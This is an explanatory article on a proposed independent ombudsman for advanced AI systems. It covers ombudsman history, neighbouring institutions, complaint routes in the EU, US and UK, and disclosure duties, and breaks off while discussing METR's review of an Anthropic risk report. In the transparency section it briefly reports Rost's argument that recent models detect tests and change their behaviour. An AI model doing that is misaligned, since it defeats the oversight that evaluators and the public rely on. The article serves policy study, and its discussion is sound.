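# An ombudsman or integrity review body for advanced AI systems

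## What an ombudsman is and how it differs from a regulator, an auditor and a court

An ombudsman is an independent official or office that investigates complaints and usually recommends remedies instead of ordering them. Most ombudsmen deal with complaints against government departments, councils, banks or energy suppliers. An ombudsman or integrity review body for advanced AI systems would do the same for chatbots and similar products. It would be a public body, independent of government and AI companies, to which people could bring concerns about an advanced AI system. Here, "advanced AI system" means a highly capable general-purpose model together with the product through which people use it.

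Such a review body would examine transparency, user dependency and system integrity. Transparency concerns whether the statements of the provider (the company that develops the system or offers it to users) are true, timely and complete enough to check. User dependency is reliance that a person cannot reduce without marked distress or loss of ability to function. System integrity concerns whether the system in use is the one the provider describes and stays within the provider's stated limits. No existing body appears to have a remit (the matters it may or must examine) that covers all three. The idea has no single founding text, though people have proposed parts of it. Much of the rest has to come from the two-century history of ombudsmen in other fields.

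### Origins

"Ombudsman" is a Swedish word meaning "representative", according to nordics.info, a reference site on the Nordic countries. King Charles XII created the earliest office of that name in 1713, while he was in Turkey. According to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, he had been abroad for almost 13 years and his administration at home had fallen into disarray, so he appointed a Supreme Ombudsman to watch over judges and officials and prosecute those who neglected their duties. After another king was deposed, the Riksdag (Sweden's parliament) wanted its own officer to do this work. The constitution of 1809 provided for a Parliamentary Ombudsman wholly independent of the executive, and Lars Augustin Mannerheim became the first in 1810.

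Mannerheim was a prosecutor too. Complaints were a small part of the work at first, and only about 8,000 reached the office in its first hundred years. Over time the ombudsmen began admonishing officials for minor faults instead of prosecuting them. The Riksdag wrote that practice into their instructions in 1915, and advice slowly replaced punishment. Making recommendations rather than giving orders now seems central to the job, but it developed late.

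Other countries were slow to copy the office. Finland adopted it in 1919, Denmark in 1955, New Zealand in 1962 and Britain in 1967. Seneviratne's *Ombudsmen 2000* treats a 1961 report, *The Citizen and the Administration*, as the usual starting point for the British schemes. The International Ombudsman Institute (2026), the global association of these offices, now has around 200 member institutions in 100 countries. Caseloads have also changed. The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reports that 28 ombudsman services in Belgium received over 117,000 questions and complaints in a year, about 60% of them on consumer matters such as telecoms, banking and energy.

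### Public-sector, industry and workplace ombudsmen

In *The Original Recipe*, Axberger (2009), then one of Sweden's ombudsmen, asked whether an ombudsman represents parliament, the public, the person complaining, or human rights in general, and answered that the Swedish office was and remains parliament's independent watchdog. Elsewhere the answer depends on the type of office.

A public-sector ombudsman handles complaints about government. Parliament elects the ombudsman or has a say in the appointment (International Ombudsman Institute, *About the IOI*), and taxpayers fund the office. The ombudsman's job is to protect people against unfair decisions, abuse of power and maladministration (bad or careless administration), usually by issuing a report with recommendations. In Britain, the Parliamentary Ombudsman sends provisional views to the head of the department concerned, considers the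 reply and then issues a final report. The Cabinet Office (2022), the ministry responsible for ombudsman policy, describes the report's recommendations as "not legally binding".

Industry ombudsmen handle customers' complaints against private companies. Australia's first, in 1989, and New Zealand's first, in 1992, were both in banking. *Ombudsmen specialise in dispute resolution*, published by ANZOA, the association of ombudsmen in those two countries, attributes their growth partly to the privatisation of public services and partly to a wish that industries should take responsibility for their own complaints. The member companies share the costs. Some companies have to join. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What's in a name* (2008) describes Australian legislation that denies a company a licence to serve the public unless it belongs to its industry's scheme. These ombudsmen can often do more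 than recommend. In British private-sector schemes, the decision binds the company if the complainant accepts it, and a complainant who rejects it can still go to court.

Employers also appoint workplace ombudsmen, or "ombuds", for their own staff or members. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community* (2026) presents the profession's current standards alongside a January 2026 draft. Under both, the ombuds is an informal, off-the-record resource who does not conduct formal investigations or adjudicate. The ombuds listens, explains the options, and reports patterns of problems to senior leaders without naming anyone.

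Organisations disagree about whether this last office should be called an ombudsman. The International Ombuds Association regards an ombuds as independent if the office is separate from the rest of the organisation and reports to its highest level. ANZOA, however, holds that an internal ombudsman is not independent. The Cabinet Office agrees with ANZOA in its *Guidance on new Ombudsmen scheme* and instructs departments to use the word only for schemes that are truly separate from the bodies they investigate. By that test, an ombuds inside an AI company could help a worried engineer but could not be the review body. The title guarantees little anyway, since the Centre for Competition Policy (2025) counts Britain's financial and energy ombudsmen as archetypes but remarks that others "may be viewed as little more than trades associations".

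### The classical features

Public-sector and industry ombudsmen both handle complaints for free, and people do not normally need a lawyer. They are independent of the organisations they investigate and do not take sides. ANZOA's *If it isn't an ombudsman, don't call it one* states that an ombudsman is neither an advocate nor a regulator. Ombudsmen use an inquisitorial method, which means they investigate what happened themselves instead of presiding while two parties argue.

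Ombudsmen investigate in private. According to the Cabinet Office, British ombudsmen commonly name the organisation in published case summaries but not the complainant. Ombudsmen can examine records, interview witnesses and bring in experts, but their power to compel evidence varies by office. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman is among the stronger ones, with the same powers as a court to summon witnesses and obtain documents, except Cabinet papers.

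At the end of an investigation, an ombudsman reports what happened and whether it was wrong, and recommends what the organisation should do about it. The ombudsman can ask for what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, without following strict law or precedent, and can propose changes that help future users as well as the complainant. The Cabinet Office reports that public bodies normally comply, for reasons that include law, contract, pressure from regulators, publicity and the ombudsman's moral standing.

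Many ombudsmen can also open an own-initiative investigation, which does not require a complaint. On 3 December 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened one into how the European Commission handles allegations that member states have broken EU law (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints*, 2026). Wales and Northern Ireland give their public ombudsmen this power. Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission is reviewing whether public ombudsmen should do more about systemic failures before they turn into scandals, and its final report is due in February 2027. It writes in its *Ombudsman Review* that the evidence so far suggests the power has helped uncover the mistreatment of people whose circumstances may stop them from complaining.

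### Four neighbouring institutions

A regulator enforces rules and can punish those who break them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine online platforms that fail in their duties under the Online Safety Act. But *Online safety super-complaints* (Ofcom, 2026) states that it is "not empowered to act on or investigate individual complaints". People can report a problem, and Ofcom uses the reports to spot trends. Since January 2026 eligible organisations, though not individuals, have also been able to lodge a "super-complaint", a documented case that a service poses a risk of significant harm. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, also cannot resolve individual complaints, but it uses them to help choose its targets. Regulators therefore treat complaints mostly as information, whereas an ombudsman owes each complainant an answer.

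An auditor checks what a company claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside verification of leading AI developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information" such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but the researchers judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Access today mostly comes through private contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. A model evaluator has the narrower job of testing how a particular system behaves.

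Accident investigators try to find out why something went wrong so that it does not happen again. In the United States, a statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *TITLE 49* requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aircraft accident and publish its report. After a seaplane crash in Washington State killed ten people in 2022, the Board traced the loss of control to a missing lock ring. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer has since changed its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the part it secures.

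The NTSB does not apportion blame. Federal regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties, and a separate statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. It cannot compel anyone to act on a recommendation, but according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the recipient must reply formally and say what it will or will not do and why. In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations. It also closed 67 as acceptably dealt with and nine as not acceptably dealt with. Many of the closed recommendations were presumably issued in earlier years, since closing one usually takes several years.

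A court decides what the law requires of the parties to a case, and its judgment binds them. According to ANZOA, ombudsmen arose in large part because courts are expensive and slow for ordinary consumers and poorly equipped to notice when many separate disputes have the same cause.

| Institution | What starts its work | Evidence it can demand | What it decides | Does the decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
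| Ombudsman | A complaint; in some offices, its own initiative | Records and testimony, with powers that vary by office | Whether the organisation acted wrongly, and what would put it right | Public sector: usually no. Industry: often, if the complainant accepts |
| Regulator | Its own monitoring, or reports from outside | Whatever its statute lets it require | Whether a company broke a rule | Yes, often with fines |
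| Auditor or model evaluator | Usually a contract with the company | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Whether the company's claims hold up, or how a system performs | No |
| Accident investigator | An accident | Wreckage, recordings, records, testimony | The probable cause, and how to prevent a repeat | No, though US recipients must reply |
| Court | A lawsuit or prosecution | Documents and testimony, under compulsion | Legal rights and liability | Yes, subject to appeal |

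### One complaint, five institutions

Complaints about chatbots often involve a few technical terms. The *model* is the trained software that produces the replies. Each updated release is a new *model version*, though the name on the screen may stay the same. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the provider, or another company building on the model, puts at the start of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A *conversation log* is the stored record of what the user typed and what the system replied. A *safety document* here means any published account by the provider of how it tested a system, what risks it found and what limits it has set.

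Suppose a woman in Leeds has used a chatbot for months to help manage her diabetes. One day its replies become breezy and overconfident, and it advises her to skip her insulin. She does, and spends two nights in hospital. She complains that the chatbot changed overnight and gave her harmful advice.

She may be right that the answers changed but wrong about why. The provider may have switched to a new model version, edited the system prompt, or altered other software around the model. It may also have changed nothing, since models can give different answers to the same question, and she may have worded hers differently that day. As a user, she cannot tell which of these happened.

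An ombudsman with the right remit would start from her account. It would ask the provider for her conversation log, the version history and the system prompts from before and after that Tuesday, and compare them with what the provider had told its users. If the provider had made a change without telling them, the ombudsman might recommend an apology, compensation and advance notice of such changes in future.

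Ofcom would note her report but could not investigate it, and it might have no power over the chatbot. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that does not connect its user with other people, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. A regulator whose rules did cover the product would ask whether the provider had broken them, in her case or anyone else's.

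An auditor would not take her case. It might already have checked the provider's claim, in a safety document, that every new version passes a test on medical advice before release. But that check may have been out of date by Tuesday. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

An accident investigator would open a case because of the hospital stay. The NTSB covers only transport, but an AI counterpart would work back from the injury to find out what changed, who approved it, which test should have caught the bad advice and why it did not. Its recommendations might go to every company with a similar product. She would get an explanation but no money, and if the American rule on evidence applied, she could not use the report in a suit for damages.

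A court could award her money if she showed that the provider owed her a duty and breached it, and that the advice caused her injury. The court could order the provider to hand over the logs, but she would need the means to take the case that far.

Suppose instead that she had ignored the advice. There would be no accident to investigate, little or nothing to sue for, and quite possibly no broken rule. She would still want to know whether the chatbot had changed and why nobody had told her. Of the five institutions, only an ombudsman would take that up as her case.

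## The case for a new body, and the complaint routes that exist now

The patient in Leeds who ignored her chatbot's advice had a question that only an ombudsman would take up, but that alone is not enough reason to create one. Governments already run many offices that hear about problems with AI, and another would cost money and might interfere with their work.

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for a review body, but the partial proposals imply one with four premises:

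1. People have concerns about advanced AI systems that no existing body is obliged to examine.
2. Courts and companies' own complaint channels do not deal with those concerns either.
3. An outside body could find out what happened.
4. The benefit would outweigh the cost of duplicating work that regulators already do.

All four have to hold, and the last is the easiest to dispute.

### Complaining in the European Union

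The European Union has done the most to give people somewhere to complain. Article 85 of its AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority (a regulator that polices products on sale) if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. They apparently do not have to show that they were harmed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the Act does not seem to require any special standing (the right to bring a complaint and have it considered).

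Complaining is easy, but the law requires little of the authority that receives the complaint. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work and to handle them under their own procedures. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the right to complain in much the same terms. It also describes a right to demand an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That is closer to what an ombudsman might secure, but it doesn't cover a chat about insulin, which involves no such decision.

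The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the authority for some systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that, under amendments in force since 27 July 2026, the office has sole charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That should include the best-known chatbots. With some exceptions, the office also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It takes reports through the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) and *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

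| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Can the sender stay anonymous? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches of the AI Act in systems that the AI Office alone supervises | No | A reference number; a notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit; possible referral to a national authority, with consent |
| Downstream channel | Companies whose product runs on another provider's general-purpose model | Breaches by the model's provider of Articles 53 to 55, on documentation, copyright, testing and incident reports | No | A reference number; examination by the Commission; a notice if the complaint is ineligible |
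| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other breaches of the Act | Yes | A secure inbox for progress reports and follow-up questions |

If the diabetes patient had lived in Lyon, she could have filled in the complaints tool in French, under her own name. But she would have had to describe an infringement of the AI Act, and there may not have been one. The tool does not accept complaints about breaches of the Act's rules on documenting and testing general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55). The downstream channel does, but only from companies that build on the model. A firm selling a diabetes app built on the chatbot could therefore use that channel to complain about the provider's documentation, but the firm's customers could not.

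Consumer groups might do better than individuals because they can collect similar cases. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that public interest organisations may use the complaints tool. But the Commission's description of the tool does not commit the office to reaching a finding on any complaint.

The consequences of giving a name might well also deter small firms that depend on their model supplier. PPC Land reports that under the privacy statement for the downstream channel, the company complained about can see the file when it exercises its rights of defence. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the case.

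The anonymous channel is for insiders, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission opened it at the end of November 2025, but according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the law would not protect its users from retaliation until August 2026, eight months later.

The EU's ombudsman also looks at AI already, but only in the work of the EU's own institutions. In October 2026 she asked the Commission to keep better records of how outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funds, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026). The patient in Lyon could not complain to her about the chatbot, but could presumably complain that the AI Office had mishandled the case.

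### Complaining in the United States and Britain

American users can report a chatbot to the FTC. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to a CBS News report that month, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents". An inquiry like this can obtain evidence that no user could get, but it will not settle individual complaints.

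The White House has secured a voluntary agreement from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The audits may make the companies' safety claims more reliable, but they do not give users a new place to complain.

In Britain, several regulators have some responsibility for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, questioned the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, and noted that all three had remits that included AI but none focused exclusively on it. According to Computer Weekly, the regulators said in evidence that their powers cover only particular uses of AI, at the point where someone deploys a system. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or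 require prior approval for it.

These separate complaint routes would give the patient in Leeds some help. Data protection law would let her ask for a copy of her conversations, and she could complain to the Information Commissioner if the provider refused. The copy would show her what the chatbot had told her, but she would probably not get the system prompt or the version history, which she would need to find out whether anything had changed.

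The Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators tackle some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so people suffer harm without redress. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Most of the examples concern decisions organisations make about people, which is a different problem from a chatbot that changes overnight, though the gap in the law is similar.

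The first premise therefore holds if "obliged" is read strictly, because although quite a few bodies may examine a concern about an advanced AI system, hardly any are required to do so.

It is much less clear how many people have such concerns. Surveys measure general unease, which is a poor guide to how many people have a specific complaint that nobody will answer. For example, the Australian consumer group CHOICE found that 71% of consumers worried about the use of their data in automated decisions (*Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper*, 2023). Frazier (2026), in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, suspects that the incidents reported in the press may be less common than some people suggest, and he wants a hotline partly to find out.

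### Courts and company channels

The worst cases would naturally go to court, and several US states are already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to users. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often smaller and less able to prevent the harm. Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

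Better liability law would close part of that gap without an ombudsman. It would mostly help people with large losses, and would do little for people who have small losses or only have a reasonable question.

The provider's support desk is the sensible place to start with most complaints, because it has the logs and can fix a fault faster than anyone else. Ombudsmen in other fields usually expect people to try the company first. But if the company denies that anything went wrong, the user cannot check the denial.

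CHOICE goes further and argues that businesses using AI should not be trusted to regulate themselves, citing large technology companies' record of breaking consumer law. This campaigner's judgement rests mainly on how those companies behaved in older markets, which does not show that AI providers handle complaints badly. There seems to be little public information either way, which is a reason for someone outside the companies to look.

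So the second premise is strong for disputes over facts that only the provider holds, and weaker for serious injuries or for faults that a support desk can fix.

### Whether an outside body could establish the facts

An investigator with legal power to see the version history, system prompts and logs could probably work out what had changed in Leeds. Explaining why the model then gave bad advice would be harder. The Joint Committee describes AI systems as opaque, meaning it is not clear why they produce their results. A careful body might therefore make firm findings about what a provider did and told its users, but only tentative ones about what happened inside the model.

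A review body would depend on that power to see the records. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government centre that tests advanced models, is probably the nearest thing the country has to a technically capable investigator. Yet the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee that it will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. A review body that relied on goodwill would face the same limits, particularly when a company had something to hide.

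Another obstacle, the committee points out, is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British review body could pressure a company that wanted to keep selling in Britain, but it might struggle to get records or staff from California or Hangzhou.

Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a user runs one at home, the developer may have no log of the conversation. Complaints about these models would probably have to concern what the developer published or the conduct of a company that built a product on the model.

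A complaints body also hears only about problems that people notice. Chatbot users know they are using one, but the Joint Committee heard that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them in other settings. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues in *AI and the Public Sector*, written for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, that individual members of the public should not bear the burden of spotting and challenging harmful systems.

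According to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*, researchers at Berkeley found that civil society organisations had uncovered, through their own research, most of the harmful or biased AI applications discovered in recent years. A body that waited for individuals to complain would have missed many of them. A new body would therefore need to take complaints from organisations too, and to open investigations on its own initiative.

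An outside body could establish useful facts if it had compulsory powers and expert staff. A complaints office with neither would mostly repeat the provider's account.

### Who has proposed what

Berkeley researchers were early advocates of an ombudsman for AI. In a 2022 white paper from the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, they proposed that people harmed by an AI system should be able to complain to the agency overseeing it or go to court. Route Fifty reports that the ombudsman would be an "independent arbiter of disputes or complaints". The office would also keep a public record of AI incidents so that developers could learn from one another's mistakes, a task closer to an accident investigator's.

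In 2023, CHOICE backed a broader office, a digital ombudsman that would decide complaints from consumers harmed online, including by AI, and refer complaints to other bodies that were better placed to handle them. Australia's competition regulator had already recommended such an ombudsman. CHOICE also wanted a separate AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers, who could intervene in the market when a product was causing serious harm to consumers. This proposal divides the work more clearly than any of the others, because the ombudsman would handle individual complaints and the commissioner would take action against companies.

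A Canadian proposal combines the two. Taylor Owen of McGill University advised the government's AI Strategy Task Force on safety and public trust. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* recommends a statutory AI and Digital Safety Ombudsperson, who would receive complaints, investigate harms and give users information. The office would be part of a new Digital Safety Commission, which could demand data, audit algorithms and impose penalties.

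That arrangement might get the ombudsperson better evidence than a free-standing office could. But it would put the ombudsperson in an awkward position whenever a user complained that the commission had been slow or mistaken.

Other proposals that sound similar are for regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single, independent, statutory AI body. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes this body as the central point of contact for people with concerns about AI, with powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the committee would require prior approval for high-risk systems and prohibit very powerful ones that risk widespread and very serious harm, including through the ability to escape human control. A body with those duties would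 have more serious matters to handle than one person's complaint about a puzzling conversation.

Open Rights Group also wants a regulator. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes a public oversight authority with enforcement powers, independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. According to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), the authority could block AI deployments and require audits. Mackenzie-Gray Scott probably insists on independence from ministers because the paper is mainly about AI in public services, where the government is the customer.

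Two American proposals would improve how enforcers hear about problems. One is Int 919-2026, a bill before New York City's council that would set up an office of AI oversight inside the city's consumer protection department. According to the NYC Council's *Establishing an office of artificial intelligence oversight* (2026), the head of the department would appoint the office's director. The director would have to receive, review and respond to complaints that a business had used AI in breach of consumer law, and then recommend enforcement or refer the case elsewhere. Julie Won introduced the bill on 20 May 2026, and it is in committee. The duty to respond resembles an ombudsman's, but the office would be part of the enforcement agency.

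Frazier's hotline would be lighter still. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, would run one online portal, ideally for all 50 states. It would invite good and neutral experiences as well as complaints, to give officials a more balanced picture. Someone would have to vet the submissions for fakes. The submissions would help officials decide what to pursue, but the people who sent them would not get a ruling on their own case.

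Nearly all of these plans address harm or a breach of the law. The ombudsmen proposed by Berkeley, CHOICE and Owen would help people harmed by AI, and New York's office would act on violations of consumer law. The woman who ignored the bad advice would struggle to qualify under any of them. A review body that covered system integrity would have to accept a complaint that a product was no longer what its provider said it was, even if nobody had been harmed. This seems to be the largest part of the idea that nobody has yet proposed.

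### Extending the existing regulators instead

The strongest objection to a new body is that governments could give existing regulators more to do. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethical standards, decided against a new AI regulator for this reason. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* reports that most contributors to the committee's review thought a single AI regulator impractical, and that the committee concluded one "would inevitably overlap with existing regulatory bodies". But the committee accepted that regulators would need guidance from a central body on AI and on the gaps between them.

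A new ombudsman would also overlap with existing bodies. Suppose a bank's chatbot misleads a customer about a loan. The customer might complain to the financial ombudsman, the Information Commissioner or the new review body, and each could reach a different answer. Companies would have to explain the same events several times, and each office would need AI experts, who are scarce.

Several of the reformers prefer to build on existing laws and regulators. Owen argues that amended versions of two earlier Canadian bills, on online harms and consumer privacy, would put protections in place faster than a general AI law. He concedes that the amended bills may eventually fall short. CHOICE suggests that its AI Commissioner could be housed with the competition regulator.

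The Joint Committee on Human Rights, under an earlier chair, took a similar position on human rights complaints. According to Local Government Lawyer, it asked the government to consider giving the existing health and local government ombudsmen a clearer mandate to examine human rights, instead of setting up another office. That approach would work less well for AI, because those ombudsmen mainly investigate public services and the companies behind the leading chatbots are private.

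One argument for a new body is that people need to know where to go. CHOICE points out that digital harms often overlap or are ambiguous, and that a consumer can find a digital ombudsman more easily than work out whether a problem falls under privacy, human rights or consumer law. Frazier compares a dedicated AI hotline to 811, the number Americans call before digging, which gets them to the right people faster than 911 would. He worries that an AI option added to an existing hotline would collect vaguer information and be harder to find, though he accepts that the two might merge later. These are good arguments for a single point of contact, but existing regulators could provide one by sharing a website and a phone number, without a new body.

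Another reply is that the existing bodies leave gaps however well they cooperate. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, makes this case in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*. His bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor risks across the whole system. He cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 89% public support for an independent regulator. If the gaps are in enforcement, though, the remedy is a stronger regulator. We can't tell from the polling whether people would also want an ombudsman.

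The argument for an ombudsman in particular is that it would have a duty to deal with each complaint. A regulator with more powers would still, rightly, choose its cases by how much harm it could prevent, so it would seldom take up a user's small, odd problem. Parliament could order a regulator to investigate every complaint, but this would take staff away from enforcement, and the regulator would have to be neutral in disputes involving companies it might later prosecute. These are reasons to keep the two jobs separate, as CHOICE proposes.

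They do not yet justify paying for a separate office. An existing ombudsman could probably handle a few hundred unresolved disputes about advanced AI systems a year with a few specialist staff, but tens of thousands would make a dedicated body much easier to justify. Frazier's hotline would be a fairly cheap way to estimate the number, as long as officials remembered that the people who contact it may not be typical.

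### The British government's position

The British government has not accepted the case for a new AI regulator, let alone an ombudsman. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but Rijo notes that no dedicated bill had appeared more than two years later.

Ministers were due to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights by 14 November 2026. They had not done so when campaigners published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December. Privacy International signed the letter, and its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The business committee has asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

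Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026). Parliament currently has no government AI bill to which it could add a review body.

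## Transparency as a matter for review

Any law that set up a review body would have to say what counts as a failure of transparency, since people use the word for almost anything they would like a company to reveal. None of the partial proposals seems to define it closely enough for an investigator to apply. As an illustration, an investigator could ask four questions about a complaint:

1. Did the provider say anything about the matter and, if not, should it have?
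2. Was what it said true?
3. Did it say so early enough for people to act on it?
4. Could an outsider check?

All four concern the provider's statements, which an investigator can compare with the provider's records. Suppose the provider in the Leeds case had published release notes listing no changes that week, but its version history showed a new system prompt on the Tuesday. The investigator could find that the notes were wrong without deciding whether the new prompt was a good idea or why it made the chatbot breezy.

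Silence is harder to judge than a false statement, because the ombudsman must first decide whether the provider had a duty to speak. That duty could come from a statute, the provider's promises or ordinary fairness, but a provider would reasonably object to a duty that nobody had mentioned before the complaint. Judging true statements also takes some care, because an accurate sentence can still mislead.

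### Explainability and openness

Explainability concerns why a model gave a particular answer, which the provider often does not know. Transparency in the narrower sense requires the provider to give an honest account of what it does know.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and argues that disclosure works well for some systems and badly for others. American courts use a statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer withholds the methods, claiming they are a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess them if a court forced the developer to publish them. With the most capable models, Rost argues, even full access to the trained parameters and training logs is not enough, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. The argument relies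 on one analyst's ratings, and Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis, but it suggests a limit on the fourth question. An investigator could confirm that a model passed a safety test on a given date and still not know how it would behave with a patient in Leeds.

Openness means publishing the model itself, as the developers of open-weight models do. A company can do this without saying how it tested the model, and it can describe its testing fully and accurately while keeping the model private. Publication also does not settle a complaint like the Leeds one, because users of the company's own website cannot tell whether it runs the published version.

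### What people could complain about

Four kinds of complaint would fall under this heading:

- **Undisclosed changes.** The provider replaces the model version or edits the system prompt under the same product name, as may have happened in Leeds.
- **Silent rerouting.** The product sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. The provider's routing logs would show this.
- **Missing or late safety documents.** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model and its testing, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a safety report and said that it was not a frontier model. An investigator would start with what each company had promised.
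- **Claims that internal evidence contradicts.** The provider says one thing in public while its own data or staff say another. These are the most serious complaints and the hardest for a user to bring, so most would probably come from insiders or outside experts.

A disclosure can also be true but late. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. An investigator would want to know when the company discovered the problem and who could have used the information sooner.

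The body would need some threshold for which changes require notice. Providers adjust their products constantly, and notices about every adjustment would make the few important ones easy to miss. A sensible rule might cover changes that would alter how a reasonable user relied on the product, such as a new model behind a chatbot that gives medical advice.

### Disclosure duties in the EU, California and New York

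Some of these complaints could rest on existing law, though much of what the law makes providers disclose goes to officials or business customers.

| Law | What the provider must tell the public | What it must tell officials or business customers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious; a summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Technical documentation, if the AI Office asks; a model's capabilities and limits, for companies that build on it; serious incidents with the most powerful models | Yes |
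| California's SB 53 | For the largest developers, a safety framework; for each new or substantially modified frontier model, a transparency report | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; for the largest developers, summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
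| New York's AI companion law | That the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation | Nothing comparable | Since November 2025 |

SB 53 comes closest to addressing whether developers' statements are true. It forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Harm to one patient from a chatbot's bad advice about insulin would fall far below that threshold.

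None of the four laws clearly requires a provider to tell ordinary users that it has changed the model. Older consumer law may do more. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content applies when a trader changes a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity with the contract. The trader must tell the consumer clearly, and must give reasonable notice if the change will harm the consumer's use of the service by more than a minor amount. The patient in Lyon might therefore have a better complaint under that directive than under the AI Act. The patient in Leeds would have to rely more on the provider's own promises.

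### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, provides the best recent example of an outsider checking a provider's statement against internal evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, assessed the dangers of the company's own models. One section dealt with the risk that AI would speed up AI research beyond what people could manage.

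In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy uses that factor as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

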